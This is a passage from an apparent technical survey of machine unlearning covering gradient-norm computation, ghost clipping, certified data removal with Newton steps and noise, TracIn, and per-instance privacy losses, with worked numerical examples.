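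The real saving in arithmetic is far smaller, because finding the gradient of an average loss still requires sending derivatives back through the network for every example. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* (Goodfellow, 2015) counts the operations for $m$ examples in a network with $n$ layers of width $p$. One backward pass over the whole batch takes $O(mnp^2)$ operations, and so do $m$ separate passes over single examples. Separate passes are much slower in practice because processors work best on large batches, but the work can be parallelized without giving up the exact norms.

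### Exact norms for linear layers

Goodfellow's solution uses two vectors that an ordinary backward pass already produces. A linear layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix of weights. Let $\delta$, the error vector, hold the derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The derivative with respect to the weight from input $l$ to output $k$ is $\delta_k h_l$, so the sum of the squares over all the weights factorises:

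$$\sum_{k,l}(\delta_k h_l)^2=\Big(\sum_k\delta_k^2\Big)\Big(\sum_l h_l^2\Big).$$

The norm of the layer's gradient is the norm of its error vector times the norm of its input. If the error vector is $(0.3,-0.4)$ and the input is $(2,1,2)$, their norms are 0.5 and 3, so the gradient norm is 1.5. Computing the six derivatives individually gives the same result, since their squares sum to 2.25. A bias counts as one more input with the constant value 1. The squared norm for the whole network is the sum of the squared norms of all the layers.

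The result is exact and takes only $O(mnp)$ extra operations. It would have worked for Becker and Liebig's experiments, because their networks had only fully connected layers. On the handwritten digits, such a network has about 567,000 weights, but the formula needs only about 2,600 squares for each image. Their bound therefore approximated a quantity they could have computed exactly in almost the same number of operations.

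### Long texts and shared weights

A language model applies the same weights to every token, so a passage's gradient for one layer is a sum of products, one for each token, and these can reinforce or cancel each other. With inputs $a_t$ and error vectors $\delta_t$ for tokens $t=1,\dots,T_s$, the squared norm is

$$\Big\|\sum_t\delta_t a_t^{\top}\Big\|^2=\sum_{t,u}(a_t^{\top}a_u)(\delta_t^{\top}\delta_u).$$

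Li and colleagues introduced this version for differentially private training, which shortens every per-example gradient to at most a fixed length $C$ and then adds noise. The shortening requires only the norms, which the first backward pass provides. The software then multiplies each example's loss by $C$ divided by its gradient norm, or by 1 if the norm is below $C$, and a second backward pass gives the sum of the shortened gradients. Li and colleagues call the method ghost clipping because it never forms the individual gradients. It used about a third of the memory of a standard library that stores them. Computing an unlearning score would require only the first pass. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar layer-by-layer calculation to compute a gradient norm for each answer a language model generates.

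The formula compares every token with every other, so its memory use grows with the square of the passage length. Gray and colleagues instead compute each example's gradient one layer at a time during the ordinary backward pass, record its norm and add the gradient to the total. This method is also exact, and the number of extra operations per layer does not depend on the passage length. They estimate that ghost clipping moves less data only when $2T_s^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer, where $T_s$ is the passage length in tokens. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that means passages shorter than about 2,900 tokens.

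In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) approximate the norm to save memory on long passages. They multiply each token's error vector by the same random matrix to shorten it to about 32 numbers, then compute the norm from the shortened vectors. The table applies their memory formulas to one passage and a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, and gives the number of extra values to store, in millions.

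| Tokens in the passage | Full gradient for the layer | Ghost clipping | Random projection to 32 numbers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 16.8 | 200 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 16.8 | 20,000 | 3.3 |

The estimate is right on average. With 32 random directions, the standard error of a layer's squared norm is at most $\sqrt{2/32}$, or 25 per cent. That error would hardly matter for the efficacy score, which ranged over twenty orders of magnitude for single images in Becker and Liebig's experiments. When Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, their method performed about as well as exact clipping. It used up to 40 per cent less memory and halved the computation for the largest linear layer.

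The layer formulas have one common exception. Many language models use a single matrix both to encode the input words and to score the possible next words. El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, point out that the gradient for this matrix is the sum of two contributions, so its squared norm is

$$\|g_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|g_{\text{out}}\|^2+2\,g_{\text{in}}^{\top}g_{\text{out}}.$$

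Adding the two squared norms omits the last term. If both contributions have length 3, the sum is 18, but the true value is 36 if they point the same way and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Twice the sum is still an upper bound on the true value. El Mais and colleagues know of no way to compute the missing term without forming the gradients. Anyone applying ghost clipping to such a model should therefore check how the software handles the shared matrix before calling the norm exact.

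Gray and colleagues also found a way to estimate the noise scale with much less computation. They measured it only in the normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values and contain few of its parameters. In a language model with 111 million parameters, this estimate closely tracked the noise scale of the whole model, and measuring it did not slow training. However, the gradients in these layers are much smaller than elsewhere, so their norm cannot replace the full gradient norm in an efficacy score.

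### Scores from the last layer

Some shortcuts need no backward pass. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the error vector at the final layer is $p-y$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has 1 for the correct label and 0 for the rest. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first is correct, the error vector is $(-0.3,0.2,0.1)$, with length 0.37.

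Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, use this length to bound the whole gradient. In each layer, the gradient can be no longer than the layer's input times the most that the later layers can magnify an error on its way back times the final error. Let $\rho$ be the largest value of the first two factors multiplied together, over all layers and examples. For a network with $L$ layers,

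$$\|g_z\|\le L\rho\,\|p-y\|.$$

They wanted to speed up training by choosing the examples with the longest gradients more often. This requires only the gradients' relative sizes, so they dropped the constant $L\rho$. The final error then serves as a proxy for ranking examples, though it is no longer a bound. The proxy worked well on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Over 16,384 comparisons, selection probabilities based on the final error differed from those based on the true norm by a total squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.017 for probabilities based on the loss.

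Dropping the constant causes more trouble in unlearning because $\rho$ depends on the weights. It is the same for all examples in one model but may differ between the original model and the unlearned one. The final error is therefore much better for ranking forgotten points within a model than for comparing gradient norms across models, which is what the efficacy score is meant to do. With the constant kept, the inequality gives an upper bound on the norm and therefore a lower bound on the score, whereas Becker and Liebig's bound on the score is an upper one. But the lower bound may be very loose, because $\rho$ is a worst case over every layer and example.

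Applying Goodfellow's formula to the last layer alone gives an upper bound on the efficacy score, as Becker and Liebig's method also does. For each point, the norm of the layer's gradient is $\|p-y\|$ times the length of the layer's input. The bound is the inverse of the average squared norm over the forget set. It holds because leaving out the other layers can only make the trace smaller, which makes its inverse larger. Computing it takes one forward pass per point, and gradients from different points cannot cancel because the norms are squared before they are averaged. If the last layer accounts for a tenth of the trace, the bound is ten times the score.

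Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, arrived at the same final error by a different route. Their EL2N score is the average of $\|p-y\|$ for one example, at a given stage of training, over several training runs. It approximates the average gradient norm, which they call GraNd. If $\psi_k$ is the gradient of the model's raw score for class $k$, the gradient of the loss is

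$$g_z=\sum_k(p_k-y_k)\,\psi_k.$$

When the $\psi_k$ are perpendicular and all have length $c$, the norm is exactly $c\,\|p-y\|$. Paul and colleagues assume that these conditions roughly hold and that $c$ is similar for all examples. Their experiments suggest that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs.

Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, found that GraNd scores computed before training, at the random starting weights, were correlated with the norm of the input. Goodfellow's formula suggests that this happens because an untrained network makes similar errors on most examples, so differences in the first layer's gradient come largely from the input. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their original results for untrained networks, which Kirsch traced to a software bug.

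EL2N estimates the gradient norm from the model's outputs alone, so it provides no evidence about what the earlier layers still contain.

### Random projections for influence scores

Influence functions depend on the directions of gradients as well as their lengths. Sindlinger and colleagues multiplied each gradient, which had about 100 million entries, by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns and stored the much shorter result to save space. A random projection of this kind approximately preserves the lengths of a fixed set of vectors and the distances between them, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The number of rows required grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors.

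This justifies random projections for gradient norms, but not for influence. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that influence depends on an inverse curvature matrix, which can greatly magnify small components of a gradient. For example, a gradient might be $(1,0.1)$, with curvatures of 1 and 0.0001 in the two directions. Dropping the second component reduces the squared length by about 1 per cent, from 1.01 to 1, but it reduces self-influence, leaving out the factor $1/n$, from $1+0.01/0.0001=101$ to 1.

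Without damping, Hu and colleagues prove that the projection must have at least as many rows as the rank of the curvature matrix, which in a large network is often about the number of training examples. With damping $\lambda$, the number of rows depends instead on the effective dimension,

$$\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\lambda},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the curvatures in the different directions. If 10 directions have curvature 1, 990 have curvature 0.0001 and the damping is 0.01, the rank is 1,000 but the effective dimension is about 20.

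The guarantee can be weak for self-influence because it limits the error to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the undamped value, which may be much larger than the damped value that the method estimates. For the gradient $(1,0.1)$, damping of 0.01 reduces self-influence from 101 to 1.98. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the permitted error is 10.1, about five times the damped value. The actual error may be far smaller.

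### Faults that the bound inherits

The bound is faster to compute than the efficacy score but has the same faults. Even a perfectly tight bound cannot distinguish successful forgetting from damage to the model. In the two-weight model, for example, the forget set has one point, so the bound equals the score and also ranks the damaged model above the retrained one.

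## When does a small gradient guarantee that a point has been removed?

A small gradient can guarantee removal, but it has to be the gradient of the loss on the retain set, not on the forgotten points as in the efficacy score. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) take the gradient of the total retain-set loss at the weights that unlearning produces, and call it the gradient residual. It is zero when the unlearned model is at a minimum of that loss, and if the loss has only one minimum, a retrained model ends up there too.

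Certified removal is a method for linear models, such as logistic regression, trained with a penalty on large weights. It takes a Newton step towards the weights that retraining without the point would give, bounds the residual that the step leaves, and uses random noise in the training objective to hide that residual.

### Two gradients that start out equal and opposite

In the earlier regression, removing (3,6) leaves the points (1,1) and (2,2). At slope $w$, the gradient of their summed loss is $5(w-1)$.

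| Model | Slope | Retain-set gradient | Gradient on the forgotten point |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before removal | 1.643 | 3.21 | −3.21 |
| After the influence step | 1.413 | 2.07 | −5.28 |
| After the Newton step | 1 | 0 | −9 |

The retain-set gradient falls to zero as the slope approaches its retrained value, while the gradient on the forgotten point keeps growing. If an unlearning method overshot to a slope of −1, the efficacy score would improve further, but the retain-set gradient would be −10, showing that the model's fit to the retained data had suffered.

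The two gradients cancel before removal because the gradient over all the data is zero at the fitted slope. So if a point has a small gradient in a fully trained model, the gradient residual is already small before any unlearning. Whether the model also retains little about the point depends on curvature. If the retain-set loss $L_R$ curves upwards by at least $m$ in every direction, then

$$\|\theta-\theta_R\|\le\frac{\|\nabla L_R(\theta)\|}{m},$$

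where $\theta_R$ is the retrained model's weights. In the regression, $m=5$, and the residual of 2.07 after the influence step puts the slope at most 0.41 from its retrained value, which is the exact distance.

The two-weight model lacks this curvature. Without the lone point (0,1), $m=0$, so the zero residual at the original weights puts no limit on the distance. With the small penalty on large weights, the residual is 0.0099 and the curvature is 0.01, so the bound is 0.99, which is also the true distance. Whether a residual is small therefore depends on the curvature, and certified removal needs the penalty to provide some curvature.

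### Bounding what the Newton step leaves

A Newton step reaches the minimum exactly only when the loss is quadratic. For other losses, Guo and colleagues bound the residual. Their models minimise

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta^{\top}x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

Each point brings its own share of the penalty, so removing a point takes away the gradient $\Delta=g_z+\lambda\hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ is the original minimum. With $H$ as the retain-set Hessian at $\hat\theta$, the Newton step is $s=H^{-1}\Delta$. The retain-set gradient starts at $-\Delta$. If the Hessian stayed the same along the step, the gradient would change by $Hs=\Delta$ and end at zero. The residual comes entirely from the change in the Hessian:

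$$\nabla L_R(\hat\theta+s)=(H'-H)\,s,$$

where $H'$ is the average Hessian along the step.

Suppose that every input has length at most 1, that no per-example gradient is longer than $C$, and that the second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most $\gamma$. Each of the $n-1$ remaining points then adds at most $\gamma\|s\|$ to the change in the Hessian. The penalty gives $H$ a curvature of at least $\lambda(n-1)$, which limits the step to a length of $2C/(\lambda(n-1))$. Together these give the worst-case bound:

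$$\|\nabla L_R(\hat\theta+s)\|\le\gamma(n-1)\|s\|^2\le\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)}.$$

For logistic regression, $C=1$ and $\gamma=1/4$, so the bound is $1/(\lambda^2(n-1))$. With 10,001 training points, the bound is 1 when $\lambda=0.01$ and 100 when $\lambda=0.001$. A bound of 100 is useless because the retain-set gradient has norm at most 2 even before the step.

A tighter bound uses the actual step and data. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the retained inputs, and $\|X\|$ its spectral norm, the most that it can stretch a vector of length 1. Then

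$$\|\nabla L_R(\hat\theta+s)\|\le\gamma\,\|X\|\,\|s\|\,\|Xs\|.$$

The vector $Xs$ lists how much the step changes the model's raw score on each retained point. In the worst case, all the inputs point the same way and the step lies along them. If 10,000 inputs of length 1 are instead spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, $\|X\|$ is 10 rather than 100, and the new bound is a hundredth of $\gamma(n-1)\|s\|^2$ for the same step.

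Guo and colleagues found that, for a classifier that distinguishes handwritten threes from eights, the data-dependent bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, and the true residual was far lower still. The data-dependent bound depends mostly on the length of the removal step, which was longest for oddly shaped digits and shortest for typical ones. Certified removal is therefore hardest for the points a model is most likely to memorise.

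### Why a small residual still needs noise

In the two-weight model with the small penalty, retraining without (0,1) makes the second weight exactly zero. If an unlearning method leaves that weight at 0.001, the gradient residual is only 0.00001. But anyone who knows the rest of the data can tell that the model was trained on (0,1), because retraining could never produce that weight. Guo and colleagues make the same argument with a larger regression. The $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ definition fails if an observer can always tell the two models apart, however close they are.

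Their remedy is to add a random term $b^{\top}\theta$ to the training loss, with a new random vector $b$ for each training run. After a Newton step with residual $u$, the weights satisfy

$$\nabla L_R(\theta)+b=u,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \nabla L_R(\theta)+(b-u)=0.$$

The second form is the condition for an exact minimum when the random vector is $b-u$. Someone who sees the weights cannot tell whether training drew $b$ and unlearning left the residual $u$, or retraining drew $b-u$ and left no residual. If the two draws are almost equally likely, the weights reveal almost nothing about which happened.

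For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, the guarantee holds as long as the bound on the residual is at most

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c},\qquad c=\sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, $c$ is about 4.39, so the noise needs a standard deviation of at least 4.39 times the bound. A looser bound requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Least-squares regression needs no noise, because the Newton step leaves no residual.

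The noise must be included from the start of training, so a model trained without it cannot get this certificate later. The certificate also compares the unlearned model with one retrained with noise, rather than with the most accurate model the retain set could give.

### Repeated deletions

Each deletion adds its own residual, and in the worst case their lengths add up, so ten deletions made one at a time can leave ten times the residual of one. Deleting all ten points in a single step makes the worst-case bound about 100 times the bound for one point, because the step uses the same Hessian for all of them. Guo and colleagues keep a running total of the data-dependent bounds and retrain when the total exceeds $\sigma\varepsilon/c$.

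They tested this on a million photographs of scenes, with a linear classifier on top of a network trained on public images. Adding enough noise and regularisation to support more than 10,000 deletions at $\varepsilon=1$ lowered test accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

A company that publishes an updated model after every deletion has a further problem, because an observer can compare the versions. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*, certify the whole sequence of released models, even when people decide what to delete after seeing earlier releases. To produce each release, they take one Newton step from the original model to account for all deletions so far, then add Gaussian noise.

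The bound on the step's error after $m$ deletions grows as $m^2$. With fresh noise at every release, the variance needed for $M$ single deletions is proportional to

$$1^4+2^4+\dots+M^4\approx\frac{M^5}{5}.$$

A single release after all $M$ deletions needs noise with a variance proportional to $M^4$. Publishing every version with fresh noise multiplies that variance by about $M/5$, or 20 for 100 deletions. Kuang and Xia avoid this increase by keeping the old noise and adding a little more each time. Two successive releases then share most of their noise, and comparing them reveals only how much the error changed. The bounds on these changes add up to $M^2$, the bound on the final error, so the largest variance is about the same as for a single release.

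The difference appeared in simulations of four-parameter logistic regression, where the number of deletions grew with the dataset, up to 1,974 from 128,000 records. As the datasets grew, the models released with accumulated noise got closer to the retrained models, while those released with fresh noise got further away. The theory requires a convex, smooth loss and a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grows.

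### As many parameters as training points

When the number of parameters $p$ is comparable to the number of training points $n$, one Newton step may not be enough to remove even a single point. Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, proved that two steps are enough and argued that one is not. Rubinstein and Hopkins' error analysis doesn't cover this setting because it assumes far fewer parameters.

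The Newton step itself still works, since its distance from the retrained weights shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. The trouble comes from the noise that has to hide this distance. Zou and colleagues want a guarantee with $\delta=0$ and use Laplace noise, whose total length is about $p/\varepsilon$ times the distance. In their set-up, noise of a given length shifts a prediction by about that length divided by $\sqrt n$. The shift after one step is therefore about

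$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{p}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\frac{p}{n\varepsilon},$$

which does not shrink as the dataset grows if $p$ grows with it. A second step reduces the distance to about $1/n$ or less, and the shift then does shrink.

Five months later, a group including three of the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025) proved that one Newton step is enough with Gaussian noise, whose length grows with $\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. They also changed the guarantee, so that distinguishing an unlearned model from a retrained one must be at least as hard as deciding which of two normal distributions a single number came from, when both have standard deviation 1 and their means are $\varepsilon$ apart. Kuang and Xia use the same criterion. In simulations with $n=p$ between 500 and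 5,000, the error of the one-step method fell roughly as $1/\sqrt p$ with Gaussian noise and stayed flat with Laplace noise. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the noise and the definition of the guarantee as well as on the accuracy of the Newton step.

### Training that stops early

Certified removal also assumes that training reached the minimum. If training stopped early, the retain-set gradient includes a remainder from the unfinished training, all of which must be counted as possible influence of the deleted point. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) measured this effect on a penalized linear regression. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate gave an $\varepsilon$ of about 4,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. It became competitive only after 5,000 steps or more.

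Their own method does not need a minimum. It continues training on the retain set for $K$ noisy steps and sets the noise separately for each deleted point. At training step $k$, leaving out point $i$ would have changed the update by $\eta\|g_i(\theta_k)\|$, the learning rate times the length of the point's gradient. Each later step multiplies such a difference by at most a factor $c\le1$, which depends on the curvature. After $T$ training steps and $K$ unlearning steps, the total is at most

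$$N_i=\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}c^{\,T+K-1-k}\,\eta\,\|g_i(\theta_k)\|.$$

The noise is proportional to $N_i$. This certificate uses the forgotten point's own gradient from every step of training and a limit on how long its effects can last.

The two-weight model shows why the history matters. Suppose we train for ten steps from zero weights, using the method's prescribed step size, and then take one unlearning step. The final gradient on (0,1) is zero whether or not the data contains a copy of the point. But $N_i$ is 1 without a copy, because nothing in the retain set can undo the point's effect ($c=1$), and about 0.0005 with one ($c=0.5$). In both cases, $N_i$ is exactly the distance, before noise, between the weights with and without the point.

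Benarroch and colleagues tested the method on estimating depth in photographs of rooms. They used a fixed public network for the image features and trained a linear model with 1,537 parameters on 38,400 image patches. The noise needed for the same guarantee varied about tenfold among five representative patches. Across all patches, the uniform noise level that would cover every patch was a median of 11 times the level each patch needed. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the test error was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the representative patches, compared with 4.5 metres when a single worst-case limit set the noise.

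These savings come with a narrower guarantee, which covers one fixed deletion request, not a series of them. The chosen noise level also reveals a little about the deleted point. The proof covers any smooth convex loss if the original training is deterministic, but only least-squares regression with a penalty on large weights if training is noisy, as in this experiment.

### What certificates cost in deep networks

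Deep networks violate the assumptions behind certified removal, as they do those behind influence functions, because their losses have many minima and flat directions and their training stops before it converges. ReLU units can also make the gradient discontinuous. Guo and colleagues therefore certify only a final linear layer, on top of a network trained either on public data or with differential privacy. With the differentially private network underneath, this method reached 71.2 per cent accuracy on photographs of house numbers at $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1, compared with 22.7 per cent for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

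*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) extends the Newton step to non-convex losses by limiting the length of the weight vector, but the resulting error bound is looser than the one for convex models. Most certificates for non-convex models rely on noisy fine-tuning instead, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) describes an unlearning method whose guarantee requires no assumptions about the loss. The method shrinks the weight vector to a maximum length, then trains on the retain set, capping the length of each gradient and adding Gaussian noise after each step. The caps limit how far apart the original and retrained models can be, and the noise hides the difference. The guarantee doesn't require any gradient to be small. It is relative to a retrained model that has gone through the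 same noisy steps, so it would hold even if the noise made both models useless.

In one run on CIFAR-10, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, and ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set then restored it. For a network with 20,000 parameters and a tenth of the data to forget, reaching 40 per cent accuracy took 10 epochs, compared with 18 for retraining, and reaching 50 per cent took 23, compared with 30. With a pretrained network and a small trainable part on top, reaching 60 per cent on CIFAR-100 took 32 epochs, compared with 34. The saving nearly disappears at the accuracies people would want to use.

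The noise harms larger networks more, because its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) reports that noisy fine-tuning cut a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88 per cent to below 20, and that 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

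They also argue that such certificates can hardly be both accurate and fast, because the guarantee holds for any starting weights, including random ones. If a fixed number of noisy steps turns a trained model into a good one 99 per cent of the time, then at $\varepsilon=1$ the same steps from random weights fail at most about 2.7 per cent of the time, plus a small allowance for $\delta$. Those steps would therefore also retrain a model from scratch, so unlearning cannot be much faster than the fastest retraining.

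Dolgova and Stich avoid this problem by making weaker assumptions. They replace the worst-case distance between the two starting models with an estimate of the actual distance between a trained and a retrained model. They also add noise to one block of weights at a time, so each step changes less of the network. When they removed a whole class from CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 83.4 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent after retraining. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes instead of 46.

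That time presumably excludes estimating the distance, which took ten pairs of training runs, one run in each pair with all the data and one with some of it removed. The estimate can be reused for many similar requests, but a different kind of deletion needs a new one. If the true distance for a request is larger than the estimate, the stated $\varepsilon$ is too low for that request.

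## Can gradients recorded during training predict which points are hard to forget?

The sum of a point's gradients over all of training records early changes to the weights that its final gradient no longer shows. Benarroch and colleagues use such a sum to set the noise for a certified deletion. Other researchers use these sums without certifying deletion, to rank training points by their effect on the model or by how long they will take to unlearn.

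Memorised points can account for much of the gradient. In an experiment in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), the 10 per cent of training examples with wrong labels contributed about as much to the gradient norm over training as all the correctly labelled examples together. A single checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) shows much less about which points are memorised. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) reports that the loss at one checkpoint picked out only 19 of the 500 most memorised images in CIFAR-100. Averages over training track memorisation better. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) cites a strong rank correlation between memorisation scores and the model's average confidence in the correct label over training, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026)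 uses the average loss to track memorisation.

However, according to *SoK*, a 2023 survey of memorisation, long gradients mainly show that an example is difficult for the model, so they do not prove memorisation. For example, the badly formatted documents that Zhang and colleagues' models never learned probably kept long gradients throughout training, so the sum of their gradient lengths would be high despite their low memorisation scores.

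### TracIn

TracIn is the simplest such sum. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from one training step on a single example $z$. The step moves the weights by $-\eta g_z$, so the loss on another example $t$ falls by about $\eta\,g_t^{\top}g_z$. Adding this up over every step that uses $z$ gives

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,t)=\sum_{k:\,z\text{ used at step }k}\eta_k\;g_t(\theta_k)^{\top}g_z(\theta_k).$$

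If the steps are small, the scores of all training points add up to roughly the total drop in the loss on $t$ during training. For self-influence, $t$ is $z$ itself, so each term is $\eta_k\|g_z(\theta_k)\|^2$. The empirical Fisher trace averages the same squared norm over the forget set, but only at the final weights.

The two-weight model shows what the sum recovers. The table assumes training from zero weights on the summed loss, with very small steps.

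| Second training point | Drop in prediction after retraining without it | Final gradient norm | Self-influence summed over training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0,1), nothing similar in the data | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0.8, 0.6), similar to the first point | 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 |
| (0,1), with an exact copy in the data | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The sum ranks the three cases correctly, which the final gradient cannot do. But because it divides the reduction in loss between the two copies, it gives the copied point half the score of the lone point, even though removing one copy changes nothing. Garima and colleagues consider this an advantage over leave-one-out comparisons, since the copies together do matter, but the score overestimates the effect of deleting only one of them.

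Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10 after changing 10 per cent of the labels to the wrong class that a trained model rated most likely. A network trained on these labels fitted 99.6 per cent of them, including nearly all the wrong ones. Ranking the images by TracIn's self-influence still put more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the list, compared with less than 50 per cent for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer.

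Replaying every training step is impractical, so TracIn normally uses a few checkpoints, and its scores depend on which ones. In a network for handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the sum over all training steps better than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are tiny once the loss has flattened. On CIFAR-10, TracIn found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint, and more of the mislabelled trucks with the 150th. The network probably learned these classes at different times, so a single checkpoint can miss a whole group of memorised images.

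### The unlearning error

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, try to predict the distance between the unlearned weights and the retrained weights, which they call the verification error. They approximate the whole training run using derivatives at the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_t\approx\theta_0-\eta\sum_{i}g_i(\theta_0)+\text{terms that involve Hessians}.$$

The order of the gradients in the sum doesn't matter. To unlearn a point, Thudi and colleagues add its gradient back once for every time training used it. The Hessian terms are harder to undo because they mix the point's gradient with those from other steps. With one example per batch, finding all the terms that involve the point would take at least as much computation as training, so the method leaves them in place. The unlearning error estimates their size:

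$$e=\eta^2\,\frac{\|\theta_t-\theta_0\|}{t}\,\bar\sigma\,\frac{t^2-t}{2},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps and $\bar\sigma$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, averaged over the steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 steps, a total movement of 5 and a curvature of 10, $e$ is about 2.5.

Across 160 training set-ups, the correlation between unlearning error and verification error was 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100. It was also high for Amnesiac Unlearning, at 0.91 and 0.81. In an experiment with Amnesiac Unlearning, a membership inference score had correlations of only −0.29 and −0.02 with verification error.

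The reference in these tests was much weaker than retraining from scratch. Thudi and colleagues first trained each model on all the data for at least ten epochs, then continued training with and without one batch. Even the "retrained" model had therefore been trained on the images in that batch many times. The correlations show that $e$ tracks the effect of skipping a batch late in training. The derivation also assumes a constant learning rate, and the experiments left out momentum and data augmentation, which most image classifiers use.

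The formula also has no term for the point to be forgotten, so it gives the same value for an ordinary photograph of a cat and for one labelled "chair". It therefore cannot rank training points, though it can compare ways of training a model. Thudi and colleagues used it this way when they added a penalty on the spread of the model's raw outputs, which keeps the weights closer to where they started. On a classifier of film reviews, a moderate penalty reduced the unlearning error from 85.1 to 8.9 and the verification error from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92 per cent.

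### Per-instance privacy losses

Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, give every training point its own score, with a proof that links it to retention. The proof concerns noisy gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the gradient at each step. Training with and without a point $x$ then produces two overlapping distributions of final weights, $P$ and $Q$. The Rényi divergence measures how much they differ:

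$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to models that are much more likely with the point than without it.

At a step that uses $x$, the point shifts the centre of the noise by its gradient. Two normal distributions with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $d$ apart have a divergence of $\alpha d^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a gradient twice as long makes the divergence four times as large. Most steps don't use $x$, however. If each batch includes it with probability $q$, the bound for one step at $\alpha=2$ is

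$$\ln\!\left(1+q^2\left(e^{\|g_x\|^2/\sigma^2}-1\right)\right).$$

With $q=0.01$, a gradient of length $\sigma$ contributes 0.00017, one of length $3\sigma$ contributes 0.59 and one of length $10\sigma$ contributes 91. A few steps with long gradients can therefore make up most of the total.

The per-instance privacy loss $P(x,\alpha)$ adds up such terms over all of training, adjusted for the randomness of the weights at each step. Sepahvand and colleagues prove that the divergence between the final weights with and without $x$ is at most $P(x,\alpha)$. A low privacy loss therefore guarantees low retention, at least for noisy training, but a high one does not guarantee high retention, because the sum doesn't account for effects that later training has undone. An exact copy elsewhere in the data can also reduce a point's retention to zero while its privacy loss stays well above zero.

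### Why the number of steps grows with the logarithm

The unlearning method that Sepahvand and colleagues analyse continues the noisy training on the retain set. Each step brings the distribution of weights closer to the one that endless training on the retain set would produce, and the bound on the remaining difference shrinks by a constant factor. After $k$ steps, the divergence from a retrained model is at most

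$$\big(a\,P(x,4\alpha)+b\big)\,e^{-ck}+r,$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $r$ do not depend on $k$. Bringing this below a target $\delta$ takes

$$k\ge\frac1c\,\ln\frac{a\,P(x,4\alpha)+b}{\delta-r}$$

steps. Suppose that the bound halves every 100 steps, that $b$ and $r$ are negligible and that the target is 0.1. A point that starts at 1 needs about 330 steps and one that starts at 100 needs about 1,000, so a loss a hundred times as large only triples the work.

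The remainder $r$ never disappears. It arises because a retrained model stops after a fixed number of steps, while the unlearned model takes $k$ extra steps. The proof also assumes a smooth loss and gives no values for the constants, so it predicts which points should take longer to forget but not how long they will take.

### Estimating the loss from 35 checkpoints

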